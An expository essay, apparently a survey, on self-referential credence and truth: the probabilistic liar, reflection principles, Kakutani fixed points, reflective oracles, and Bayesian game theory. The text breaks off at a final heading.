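Demski defends degrees of truth by considering an agent that thinks in a single language. Such an agent may want to ask whether its own beliefs are true, so its language needs a truth predicate that applies to its own sentences. Tarski's theorem rules out such a predicate in classical logic, but Łukasiewicz logic allows one, at least without quantifiers. Demski, who says the essay is mostly for fun, sees a possible application to interpretability, the study of what AI systems are thinking about. Tarski's theorem might seem to imply that people can interpret only systems less capable than themselves, and a language that can describe its own meaning would avoid that limit.

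He argues for excluding sharp predicates on the grounds that "true" is a vague word, like "small". We can say that one sentence is at least as true as another, just as one box is at least as small as another, but we cannot separate absolute truth from everything very close to it. Any test that fully accepts only complete truth must also nearly accept whatever is nearly true. The exact numerical truth values belong to our model of the language.

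Critics have objected to both halves of this view. One critic argued that degrees of truth misdescribe vague words. "Large" has different meanings in different contexts, and a single number does not show which one the speaker intended. Probabilities over the possible meanings would keep that information. The critic agreed that self-reference calls for something like fuzzy values, but expected the eventual solution to look more like probability theory.

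The other objection is that people seem to understand "exactly false" perfectly well. Leaving the phrase out of a formal language doesn't remove it from English. Demski accepts that continuity is a real restriction but considers it a smaller sacrifice than many rival theories require.

His defence is more plausible for truth than for a forecaster's answers. Printing a number is an ordinary event, like printing "decline", so "Will you print a number below 1?" is a precise question even if "true" is vague.

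## Probabilities in place of truth values

A number from 0 to 1 can also measure how confident a forecaster is that a sentence is true. This number is called a credence, and the sentence itself is either true or false. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in "It will rain tomorrow" is 70% confident that the sentence is true, which is different from thinking that it is 0.7 true.

Credences combine differently from degrees of truth. Let A be "This coin will land heads" and suppose that A and its negation each have the value 1/2.

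| Compound | As a credence | As a degree of truth, weak "and" | As a degree of truth, strong "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and not A | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Like supervaluation, credence is not truth-functional, because the two rows combine the same two numbers but get different credences. Credences must instead be coherent. The *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* gives three conditions for this: logical truths have credence 1, contradictions have credence 0, and the credence in A is the sum of the credences in "A and B" and "A and not B". Coherent credences behave as if the forecaster had divided a total weight of 1 among all the ways things could be, with the credence in A equal to the weight of the cases where A is true.

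### The probabilistic liar

Let π be the probabilistic liar sentence, "The forecaster's credence in π is below 1/2". This sentence is true if that credence is below 1/2 and false otherwise.

Such sentences can describe ordinary situations. In an example by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Alice hopes for a promotion, but her boss prefers people who lack confidence, and she cannot hide how confident she is. If her credence in being promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x, so a credence of 1/2 matches her chance. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, changes the example so that her chance is 1 if her credence is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, which means no credence matches it.

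A speaker can also produce such a sentence by accident. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) imagines a candidate called Smith who says he doesn't have high credence in anything the next Prime Minister says today. Smith will be the next Prime Minister, but he doesn't know it.

Unlike the ordinary liar, the probabilistic liar π does not immediately lead to a contradiction. A forecaster with a credence of 1/2 in π has made π false, but it is no more at fault than someone who had a credence of 1/2 in heads before the coin landed tails. Michael Caie showed in 2013, however, that the forecaster cannot be coherent if it knows enough about its own credences. It is enough that whenever its credence in π is below 1/2, it is more than 1/2 confident that this is so, and whenever its credence in π is at least 1/2, it is more than 1/2 confident of that.

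1. If its credence in π is below 1/2, it has a credence above 1/2 in "My credence in π is below 1/2". But that is π, so this is impossible.
2. Its credence in π is therefore at least 1/2, so it has a credence above 1/2 in "My credence in π is at least 1/2", which is "not π".
3. Its credences in π and "not π" therefore add up to more than 1.

We could conclude that a coherent forecaster must sometimes be unsure of its own credences. Caie instead gives up coherence, because he finds it implausible that rationality could require such ignorance.

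### Does accuracy reward incoherence?

Philosophers often defend coherence by appealing to accuracy. One measure of inaccuracy is squared error, the squared difference between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones with a smaller total error whatever the truth is. Caie argues that π reverses this result. The table sums the errors for π and its negation.

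| Credence in π | Credence in "not π" | π is | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | true | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | false | 1.28 |
| 0.49 | 0 | true | 0.2601 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 |

The last row has the lowest possible error. Let x be the credence in π and y the credence in "not π". If x is below 1/2, the error is (1 − x)² + y², which is always more than 0.25. Otherwise it is x² + (1 − y)², whose lowest value, 0.25, occurs only when x = 1/2 and y = 1. Coherent credences have y = 1 − x, and their lowest error is 0.5. The most accurate credences therefore add up to 1.5.

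The usual defence of coherence compares errors while holding the truth of π fixed. On that comparison, replacing credences of 0.5 and 1 with 0.25 and 0.75 reduces the error whether π is false (from 0.25 to 0.125) or true (from 1.25 to 1.125). Caie instead lets the truth of π change with the credence. A credence of 0.25 makes π true, so the replacement raises the error from 0.25 to 1.125.

In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) replies that Caie's criterion is too demanding. Besides incoherence, it can require a forecaster to fail at introspection, to have different credences in logically equivalent sentences, and even to have negative credences. A negative credence might have the smallest error for, for example, the sentence "The forecaster's credence in this sentence is above −0.1 and below 1/2". For credences from 0 to 1, this sentence works like π. But a credence of −0.1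 makes it false, and combining that with a credence of 1 in its negation gives an error of only 0.01.

She proposes that a forecaster should judge possible credences from the standpoint of its current ones. If its current credence in π is c, it expects a credence of x to have the squared error

c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x²,

which is smallest when x = c. A forecaster that is unsure of its own credences therefore has no reason to change them, and coherence survives. A forecaster that knows its credence is 1/2 also knows that π is false, so it would do better with a credence of 0. But then it would know that π is true and would want a credence of 1, and so on. Her criterion removes the reward for incoherence without giving this second forecaster anywhere to settle.

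Betting arguments give no better guidance. Another common defence of coherence is that a forecaster with incoherent credences will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Campbell-Moore shows that once π is among the sentences, every forecaster faces such a loss. If its credence in π is c, it considers c a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if π is true. If c is below 1/2, π is true, so we buy the ticket from it and win 1 − c. Otherwise, π is false, so we sell it the ticket and win c. The forecaster loses at least 1/2 either way. Campbell-Moore concludes that one should not bet in line with one's credences in this case.

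The deeper disagreement is over whether a forecaster should take credit for truths it brings about. Greaves imagines Emily watching a child play on the grass while ten more children, who can read her mind, wait in a summerhouse. If Emily is certain that the child on the grass is there, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. If she is certain that no child is there, all ten come out. Honest credences, which are 1 for the child on the grass and 1/2 for each of the others, give a total expected error of 2.5, or 0.25 for each of the ten. If she instead denied that the child in front of her was there, she could be certain that the other ten would come out, and her total error would be only 1.

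Most people would say that Emily should believe what she sees. Konek and Levinstein (2017), whose reply Bowen describes, explain this by distinguishing epistemic acts from epistemic states. We judge an act by its effects and a state by how well it fits the world. Forming the false belief might be a useful act, but the resulting state fits the world badly. This seems a good answer to Emily's case, and it weakens Caie's argument, which also depends on judging credences by their effects. But it does not settle which credence to have in π, because any credence the forecaster could adopt changes the world it has to fit.

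### Credences that are ranges

Another response is to stop requiring a single number. Campbell-Moore's 2015 paper adapts Kripke's stages to credences by using several possible worlds. In each world, the forecaster spreads a total weight of 1 over the worlds it considers possible.

She illustrates this with an urn that holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the forecaster only whether it is yellow. There are three worlds, one for each colour. In the yellow world, the forecaster assigns probability 1 to that world. In the blue and red worlds, it assigns 1/2 to each of the two. The first stage settles "The ball is blue" in every world. The second settles "The forecaster's credence that the ball is blue is 1/2", which is true in the blue and red worlds and false in the yellow one. The third settles whether the forecaster is certain of that credence, and so on.

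Some sentences remain open in some worlds. Suppose that the forecaster gives a weight of 1/3 to each of three worlds, and that a sentence ψ is true in the first, false in the second and still open in the third. Whatever value ψ takes in the third world, the credence in ψ will be at least 1/3 and at most 2/3. So "The credence in ψ is at least 0.3" is already true and "The credence in ψ is at least 0.7" is already false, while "The credence in ψ is at least 0.5" is still open. As in Kripke's construction, a sentence that becomes true or false at one stage keeps that value at every later stage. If ψ stays open in the third world, the credence in ψ is the range from 1/3 to 2/3.

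The probabilistic liar, π, starts open in every world and can be settled only by information about which worlds it is true or false in. That information never becomes available, so the credence in π is the whole range from 0 to 1. The disjunction "π or 7 is prime" still gets a credence of exactly 1, because "7 is prime" is settled as true at the first stage.

The drawback is that some laws of probability fail. Kleene's tables leave "L or not L" undefined for the liar sentence L, so the disjunction no longer has a credence of 1. Campbell-Moore's thesis also develops a version based on supervaluation, in which the disjunction keeps a credence of 1. This version is closely linked to imprecise probabilities, which represent a forecaster's state of mind as a set of credence functions instead of a single one.

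Campbell-Moore's approach also allows a form of introspection. Let us reword π as "The forecaster's credence in π is not at least 1/2", which means the same as before when the credence is a single number but not when it is a range. After the last stage, she produces an ordinary two-valued description of each world by treating "is true" and "has a credence of at least 1/2" as applying only where the stages have established that they do. On this description, the credence in π is not at least 1/2. Plain introspection would require the forecaster to be certain of that, and therefore certain of π, which would bring the contradiction back. Her introspection principle begins "If it is true that …", so it requires nothing here, because "is true" does not apply to π.

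This solution shares a weakness with Kripke's. The final description supports π but also includes the claim that π is not true, so someone who relies on it has to assert π while refusing to call it true.

### Suspending judgement

Bowen reaches a similar answer by asking what attitude a rational person should have. She argues that we should suspend judgement about π, and that this is different from having a credence of 1/2. Someone with a credence of 1/2 in heads thinks heads and tails are equally likely, whereas someone who suspends judgement may have no view on which of two sentences is more likely.

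Bowen represents this attitude by a set of credence functions, some of which might assign π a value near 0 and others a value near 1. Such a set could mean that the person has a single credence function, but it is indeterminate which member of the set it is. Bowen prefers to treat the whole set as a determinate attitude, in which the person accepts only the comparisons on which every member agrees. For example, the person thinks rain is at least as likely as snow if every member ranks them that way, and has no opinion if the members disagree. This weakens coherence much less than Caie does, since each member of the set is still coherent.

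We can then rebuild the paradox with a sentence about the set, such as "Every credence function in the forecaster's set gives this sentence a value below 1/2". If every function gives the sentence 0, it is true. If every function gives it 1, or if the functions together give it every value from 0 to 1, it is false. Any definite set makes the sentence either true or false, so a forecaster that knows its own set has no reason to suspend judgement.

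Bowen responds to sentences of this kind by saying that it should be indeterminate which set the person has. She represents this by a set of sets, now interpreted to mean that we cannot say which member is the right one. Another sentence can mention this indeterminacy, and she responds by adding another level of indeterminacy. This produces an endless series of paradoxes and attitudes, similar to Tarski's hierarchy and Field's series of "determinately" operators. She admits that she treats the first paradox differently from the later ones.

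Her account may suit human beings, whose attitudes are often unclear, but it suits a program less well. If the forecaster stores its credence functions in a file, the file's contents are determinate, and we can inspect them.

### Knowing one's credences almost exactly

*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, gives every sentence a single coherent credence and weakens introspection very slightly. The paper came from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Christiano and his co-authors were unhappy with theories that call liar sentences "undefined", partly because nothing limits how many sentences can be undefined. This mattered to them because they were interested in self-reference,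 and these theories leave many ordinary statements about a system's own reasoning undefined.

Let P(φ) be the forecaster's credence in φ, and suppose that its language has a symbol for P. Then the forecaster can't always know its credences exactly, that is, be certain that P(φ) = c whenever P(φ) = c. The counterexample is the probabilistic liar, a sentence π equivalent to "P(π) < 1/2". Suppose the forecaster did know its credences exactly. If P(π) were below 1/2, it would be certain of π, so P(π) should be 1. If P(π) were 1/2 or more, it would be certain that π is false, so P(π) should be 0.

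Christiano and his co-authors require only that the forecaster know its credences to any desired precision. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

This is the probabilistic reflection principle. The interval is open, so P(φ) must lie strictly between a and b. If P(φ) is exactly 0.7, the forecaster can be certain that it lies between 0.69999 and 0.70001, but the principle does not make the forecaster certain that it is exactly 0.7.

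The principle forces the credence in the probabilistic liar to be exactly 1/2.

1. Suppose that P(π) is below 1/2. It then lies strictly between −1 and 1/2, so the forecaster is certain that P(π) is below 1/2. That is π, so P(π) = 1, a contradiction.
2. Suppose that P(π) is above 1/2. It then lies strictly between 1/2 and 2, so the forecaster is certain that P(π) is above 1/2. That contradicts π, so P(π) = 0, which is again a contradiction.
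3. The only remaining value is 1/2.

Neither argument works at 1/2, because every open interval containing 1/2 includes numbers on both sides of it. The forecaster knows that its credence in π is extremely close to 1/2, but assigns only a credence of 1/2 to the claim that it is below 1/2. If we replace 1/2 in π with another threshold p, the same reasoning gives a credence of p. Logical inductors revise their credences daily, and their credences in such sentences also approach p, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains.

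The principle has a converse: if the forecaster gives any credence above 0 to "P(φ) is at least a and at most b", then P(φ) is in that range. If P(φ) were outside the range, the forecaster would be certain that it was, and would give the claim credence 0. So the forecaster gives credence 0 to any claim about its own credences that is wrong by more than an infinitesimal amount.

### Kakutani's theorem

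We still need to show that some assignment of credences satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence at once. Brouwer's theorem does not apply, because it requires continuity and questions such as π have a jump. Kakutani's theorem, which has four assumptions, covers the case where F maps each point x to a set F(x) of acceptable results.

- The points form a set S that is not empty, contains all mixtures of its points, and is compact. (In a space with finitely many dimensions, a compact set is one that has a limited size and includes its own boundary.)
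- F(x) always contains at least one point of S.
- F(x) contains all mixtures of its points.
- F has a closed graph. This means that if x₁, x₂, … approach x, and acceptable results for them approach y, then y is acceptable for x.

The theorem states that some x is then an acceptable result for itself.

For π alone, we accept every result from 0 to 1 at the threshold, as we did for the earlier question about randomised answers. This fills in the jump with a vertical line, so the graph must cross the diagonal at 1/2.

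To handle all sentences at once, the proof treats each assignment of credences as a point, with one coordinate for each sentence. This space has infinitely many dimensions, which requires an extended form of Kakutani's theorem. Let S be the set of coherent assignments that give credence 1 to the forecaster's basic mathematical theory. For each P in S, let F(P) be the set of assignments in S that give credence 1 to every statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b" that is true of P.

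1. S contains at least one assignment, since we can take any model of the theory and give credence 1 to whatever is true in it and 0 to everything else. Mixtures and limits of coherent assignments are also coherent.
2. F(P) is never empty. We can choose a model in which the symbol for P stands for P itself, so that all the required statements are true, and again give credence 1 to whatever is true in it.
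3. If two assignments are both certain of a statement, so is any mixture of them.
4. To check that the graph is closed, suppose that P₁, P₂, … approach P, that Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and that each Qₙ is in F(Pₙ). If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) for every large enough n. These Qₙ are therefore certain of "a < P(φ) < b", and so is their limit Q.
5. By the theorem, some P belongs to F(P). It is certain of every true statement of this form about itself, which is the reflection principle.

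The proof needs open intervals in step 4. The values 0.4, 0.49, 0.499, … approach 1/2 without equaling it, so if we also required certainty about exact values, the graph would not be closed.

### What the reflective forecaster still lacks

The small uncertainty about exact values has a large effect on arithmetic. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 1". By the argument used for π, P(G) has to be 1, so the forecaster is certain of G, and therefore certain that P(G) falls short of 1 by at least 1/n for some whole number n. But because P(G) is 1, reflection also makes the forecaster certain that the shortfall is less than 1/10, less than 1/100, and less than 1/n for every n that we could write down.

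This is the omega-inconsistency of the previous section in a new form. Campbell-Moore describes it as a bad failure of the Gaifman condition, which requires the credence in "some number has property A" to be the limit of the credences in "one of the numbers from 0 to n has property A" as n grows. Here the first credence is 1, and the others are all 0. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* states the general result that a coherent forecaster satisfying the reflection principle gives all its weight to models containing extra, infinitely large numbers. In those models, P(G) is infinitesimally less than 1.

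The forecaster also cannot trust its own reflection principle. The principle holds for each sentence separately, but a single sentence, K, can state that it holds for all sentences and that P is coherent. If G and K were both true, P(G) would be below 1, so by K the forecaster would be certain that P(G) is below 1, which is what G states. P(G) would then be 1, contradicting G. So G rules out K, and since the forecaster is certain of G, its credence in K is 0. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves an impossibility result of this kind, and notes that the forecaster could be certain of its coherence and internally certain of reflection if we did not require reflection to hold in fact. The impossibility seems a serious limitation for a theory of self-knowledge, since the forecaster has accurate information about each of its credences but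 is certain that something is wrong with the general rule that supplies it.

The third gap is computability. Kakutani's theorem shows that suitable credences exist but gives no way to calculate them. Christiano asked whether some formula could define a set of credences that reflects on that same formula, without a special symbol for P. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* uses Kakutani's theorem again to address this question. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right credences, but without any signal that they have converged.

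A definable assignment of this kind cannot also give credence 1 to every truth of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers credences over models that all contain exactly the ordinary numbers, so every arithmetical truth has credence 1 and every falsehood has credence 0. If an arithmetical formula defined these credences for the full language, "has credence 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem forbids. One can still define the credences for simple empirical sentences and let these determine the rest, but no arithmetical formula then defines the rest.

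### Which principles can a forecaster accept?

We can also write down general laws for credence and see which ones are compatible, instead of constructing particular credences. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb 2024) does this for a language in which sentences can mention their own credences. Its basic system, RKf, has the usual laws for "not" and "or", and gives credence 1 to the truths of ordinary mathematics. A rule called Necessitation lets us conclude that a sentence has credence 1 once we have proved it in the system. RKf does not allow the reverse step, from "φ has credence 1" to φ.

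Because of the sentence G, RKf cannot include even the modest law of introspection that if P(φ) = 1, then P("P(φ) = 1") = 1.

1. Suppose that P(G) = 1. Since G is equivalent to "P(G) is below 1", the forecaster is certain that P(G) is below 1.
2. By introspection, it is also certain that P(G) = 1. It cannot be certain of both, so P(G) is below 1.
3. That is G, so we have proved G. By Necessitation, P(G) = 1, which contradicts step 2.

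Step 3 applies Necessitation to a conclusion that depends on introspection. The contradiction therefore arises only if introspection is one of the axioms, so that the forecaster is certain of everything that follows from it. Introspection might still be true of a particular forecaster. This resembles the result for K, where reflection held but the forecaster could not believe that it did.

RKf is compatible with the converse law, that if P("P(φ) = 1") = 1 then P(φ) = 1, but not with another popular principle, on which the forecaster's credence in φ should be a on the assumption that its credence in φ is a. On the assumption that P(G) = 1, G is false, so the credence in G should be 0, but the principle requires it to be 1. The forecaster avoids this conflict only if it gives no credence to P(G) = 1. That would amount to being certain of G, and Necessitation then produces a contradiction as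 before.

A stronger system, RKσ, adds the Gaifman condition that Christiano's forecaster violates. RKσ is consistent but omega-inconsistent, so its theorems cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers. Cieśliński and his co-authors regard omega-inconsistency as almost as bad as a plain contradiction. They recommend RKf, whose theorems can all be interpreted as true of the ordinary numbers.

RKf achieves this partly by requiring very little. It even allows every credence to be 0 or 1. A forecaster with such credences might be certain of π, which would make π false. This would violate no axiom of RKf, because a sentence with credence 1 need not be true. Christiano's reflection principle rules this forecaster out and fixes the credence in π at 1/2, but it does not work with the ordinary numbers.

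The same difficulty affects beliefs about future credences. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that if we assume our credence in φ tomorrow will be a, our credence in φ today should be a. Familiar objections include the case of someone who expects to take a drug tomorrow that will make them confident they can fly. Cieśliński and his co-authors add an objection that involves no loss of reason. Suppose no new evidence arrives overnight and our credences stay exactly the same. If we follow van Fraassen's principle and the axioms of RKf, we cannot be certain today that our credences will stay the same.

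## Oracles that randomise in borderline cases

A forecaster that can only answer yes or no can handle a borderline question by tossing a coin. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) develops this idea for questions about programs. Its forecaster is an oracle, which in the theory of computation is an imaginary device that a program can call while it runs to get the answer to a question. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether any ordinary program halts. It cannot in general do this for programs that call it, since such a program can do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may call that same oracle.

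The programs may also toss coins, so each has some probability of outputting 1. Each question to the oracle is whether a given program M outputs 1 with probability above a given number p. Suppose for now that M always halts and outputs 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it follows three rules.

- If the probability is above p, it answers yes with certainty.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no with certainty.
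- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer yes or no, with any odds.

If M outputs the result of a fair coin toss, the oracle must answer yes at p = 0.499 and no at p = 0.501, but it can give either answer at p = 0.5. Both answers are correct there if yes means "at least p" and no means "at most p". Calls are independent, so the oracle may answer the same borderline question differently from one call to the next.

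Suppose a program M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and runs forever with probability 0.2. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) requires the oracle to answer yes when the probability that M outputs 1 is above p, and no when the probability that M outputs 0 is above 1 − p.

| p | Oracle's answer about M |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | yes |
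| from 0.5 to 0.7 | yes or no, with any odds |
| above 0.7 | no |

The oracle can treat the missing 0.2 as if M had output 1, 0 or some mixture. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which the oracle must have a single cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7. It must answer yes for every p below the cut-off and no for every p above it, and may randomise only at the cut-off.

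### Programs that do the opposite

Let D be a program that calls the oracle with the question "Is the probability that D outputs 1 above 1/2?" and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A program can refer to itself by the same device as Quine's sentence. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, D outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

1. Suppose that q is below 1/2. Then D outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, so the oracle has to answer yes with certainty. That would make q equal to 1, a contradiction.
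2. Suppose that q is above 1/2. Then D outputs 1 with a probability below 1/2, so the oracle has to answer no with certainty. That would make q equal to 0, again a contradiction.
3. So q is exactly 1/2. D then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, which is the borderline case, and there the oracle may use any odds, including these.

If the threshold in D's question is 0.3 instead of 1/2, the oracle must answer yes with probability q = 0.7, so D outputs 1 with probability 0.3. If q were below 0.7, D would output 1 with a probability above 0.3, and q would have to be 1. If q were above 0.7, D would output 1 with a probability below 0.3, and q would have to be 0. By the same reasoning, for any threshold p, the oracle answers yes with probability 1 − p and D outputs 1 with probability p. Similarly, the reflection principle of the previous section forced the credence in a probabilistic liar with threshold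 p to be p.

A truth-teller program also asks whether its probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, but outputs 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. It therefore outputs 1 with probability q, the probability that the oracle says yes. The rules allow q to be 0, 1/2 or 1, so different reflective oracles can answer the program differently.

None of this helps predict what D will do on a particular run. D always contradicts the answer it receives, and if we call the oracle separately, our answer matches D's output only half the time. The oracle is still never wrong, because it answers a question about D's probability of outputting 1, and either answer is acceptable when that probability is exactly 1/2.

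### Why a program cannot exploit the randomness

Unlike a third truth value, a randomised answer is always either yes or no. If the oracle answered "borderline" instead of randomising, a program could output 0 after a yes and 1 after any other answer, which would bring back the declining question.

A program can still try to detect randomness by calling the oracle repeatedly. Suppose it asks the same question about itself n times, with p = 1/2, and outputs 0 only if all n answers are yes. It then outputs 1 with probability 1 − qⁿ. By the same reasoning as for D, this probability must equal 1/2.

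| Number of calls | Probability of a yes on each call |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 0.933 |
| 100 | 0.993 |

More calls push q closer to 1, but there is always a solution. The chains of conditionals in Łukasiewicz logic behaved the same way until the words "for some k" combined them into a perfectly sharp test. The corresponding program keeps calling the oracle until it gets a no, and then outputs 1. If q were below 1, the program would eventually get a no and output 1 with probability 1, so the oracle should always have answered yes. So q must be 1, which means the program never gets a no and runs forever without outputting anything. The rule for programs that do not halt permits the oracle to answer yes in this case.

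A program can estimate the oracle's odds to any precision by making enough calls, but it cannot confirm with finitely many calls that they are exactly 1/2. An onlooker can still ask whether they are, and the question has a definite answer, but the oracle does not accept questions of that kind. So the oracle avoids the strengthened liar partly by restricting the questions, as Łukasiewicz logic does. The restriction seems more natural here, because a caller sees only the oracle's answers and not its odds.

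### Finding a reflective oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs at once. This needs proof because the programs' behaviour and the oracle's answers depend on each other. The proof assigns each program, at each point in its run, a value that represents its probability of outputting 1.

- A program that has just halted with output 1 has the value 1, and one that has halted with output 0 has the value 0.
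- Before a coin toss or a call to the oracle, the value is the average of the two possible next values, weighted by their odds.
- Before any other step, the value is the same as after it.

The oracle's odds must also obey the three rules, with these values in place of the probabilities. An infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem shows that some choice of odds and values meets all these conditions. A program that loops forever without tossing coins or calling the oracle only needs to have the same value before and after each step, so any value will do. The conditions therefore don't determine how the oracle treats such a program.

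The proof gives no way of finding the oracle. Leike and colleagues supply one, in the form of a search.

1. List all the questions in a fixed order. At level k, give each of the first k questions a tentative probability of yes, chosen from the multiples of 1/2ᵏ.
2. Run the programs in those questions for at most k steps each, using the tentative probabilities with a margin for rounding. Reject the probabilities if they already break the rules.
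3. If they pass, move to level k + 1, add the next question and adjust each earlier probability by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If nothing at the next level passes, go back and try different probabilities.

A reflective oracle exists, and rounding its probabilities gives a path through the levels that never fails. Each level has only finitely many options, so the search can return to it only finitely many times. The probabilities at every level eventually stop changing, and together they converge to a reflective oracle, which is therefore limit-computable.

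No reflective oracle is computable in the ordinary sense. If one were, a program could compute, to within 1/3 and without calling the oracle, the probability that the oracle answers yes about that program at p = 1/2. The program would output 0 if the result was above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Because the program tosses no coins, the oracle must answer yes or no with certainty, and an accuracy of 1/3 is enough to tell which. The program then does the opposite of what the oracle answers, which is a contradiction.

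Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to show that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Such a program could work out where the guesses in their search settle, and so calculate the limit-computable oracle's odds in advance. Wyeth and colleagues point out, however, that an oracle can treat a non-halting program in any way, so its answers about that program can encode any probability distribution, even an uncomputable one. Some reflective oracles therefore contain the answers to the halting problem, and some are not limit-computable.

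### Players who predict each other

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a foundation for game theory in which the players are ordinary parts of the world. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second if they differ. If both players are programs that can read each other's code and do not randomise, they cannot both predict correctly. Their choices form the same loop as the two yes-or-no questions that refer to each other. If each program runs the other, neither finishes.

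A reflective oracle lets each player choose without running the other. Let u₁ be the player's expected payoff from heads and u₀ its expected payoff from tails, both between 0 and 1. The player writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. It plays heads after a yes and tails after a no. For instance, if the second player chooses heads with probability 0.6, heads pays the first player 0.6 and tails pays 0.4. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.6, and the first player chooses heads with certainty. But in that case the second player should choose tails with certainty, so 0.6 cannot be right. The only consistent result is that each plays heads with probability 1/2. Both choices then pay the same, so the oracle may randomise.

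These probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players are at a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle obeys the rules for their questions. The randomness in the players' strategies comes entirely from the oracle.

Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if not. In the three equilibria, both keep left, both keep right, or each chooses at random with probability 1/2. As with the truth-teller program, the rules do not determine which one occurs, so the choice of oracle does. The theory therefore explains why the drivers' predictions agree only by supposing that they consult an oracle that already fixes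 an equilibrium.

### The grain of truth problem

So far the players have known each other's programs. A Bayesian player instead starts by assigning a probability to each strategy its opponents might use, and updates these probabilities as it watches them play. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that in a game repeated forever, such players eventually play almost as they would at a Nash equilibrium. The result requires every player to have initially given positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others are actually using.

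This condition is hard to meet because the class of strategies must contain a player's best reply even when the player thinks its opponents might use any strategy in the class. Leike and colleagues give a small example in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. The class also includes a strategy that never defects first. The best reply to any uncertainty over this class is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may fall outside it. The class of all computable strategies also fails to meet the condition, because the best reply to uncertainty over all of them is usually not computable.

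The class that works contains every strategy that a program can carry out using one fixed reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that this class has the two properties we need.

A player's beliefs about an opponent must also be a strategy in the class. These beliefs combine the predictions of all the programs, some of which never halt and so predict nothing. The oracle supplies the missing predictions, which are the same for every player.

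The player's best reply must also be in the class. An ordinary program can calculate the values of two actions more and more precisely, but if the values are exactly equal, it may never establish this. A reflective oracle still returns an answer, and when the actions are tied, either answer gives a best reply.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, states the result for environments as well as opponents. The worlds an agent considers possible include computable worlds containing other Bayesian agents of equal power.

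If the players are uncertain about the game as well as about each other, a Bayesian player may be too cautious to learn. In Leike and colleagues' example, one player repeats "heads, heads, tails" in matching pennies, and the other always plays heads. Each is almost certain that any departure from its routine will bring it a reward of 0 forever. The first player wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins one-third, so neither takes the risk, and the first never discovers that it could win every round by always playing heads. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. A player using it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Players who do this approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they do not know at first that other players exist.

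There were several proofs that no such solution was possible, and the way around each involves the oracle. John Nachbar's proof assumed that every randomised strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart, such that the randomised strategy makes each of the counterpart's moves with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy with no such counterpart. In round t it does the opposite of the oracle's answer about the t-th program, so it departs from every deterministic strategy in the class at some point.

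Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that after small random shifts in the payoffs, two actions will almost never have exactly equal value. Rational players will then not randomise, and in matching pennies a predictable player loses. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so arbitrary shifts are impossible, and that the oracle can create exact ties through its treatment of programs that never halt. This answers the objection, but it means that the most arbitrary part of the oracle balances the players' beliefs.

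Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. If one driver's oracle predicts that people will drive on the left and the other's predicts the right, each driver will confidently mispredict the other. They suggest that a shared oracle might be a reasonable model of people with a common culture. The assumption is easier to accept for a single agent that uses the same oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings.

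### An agent that predicts its own choices

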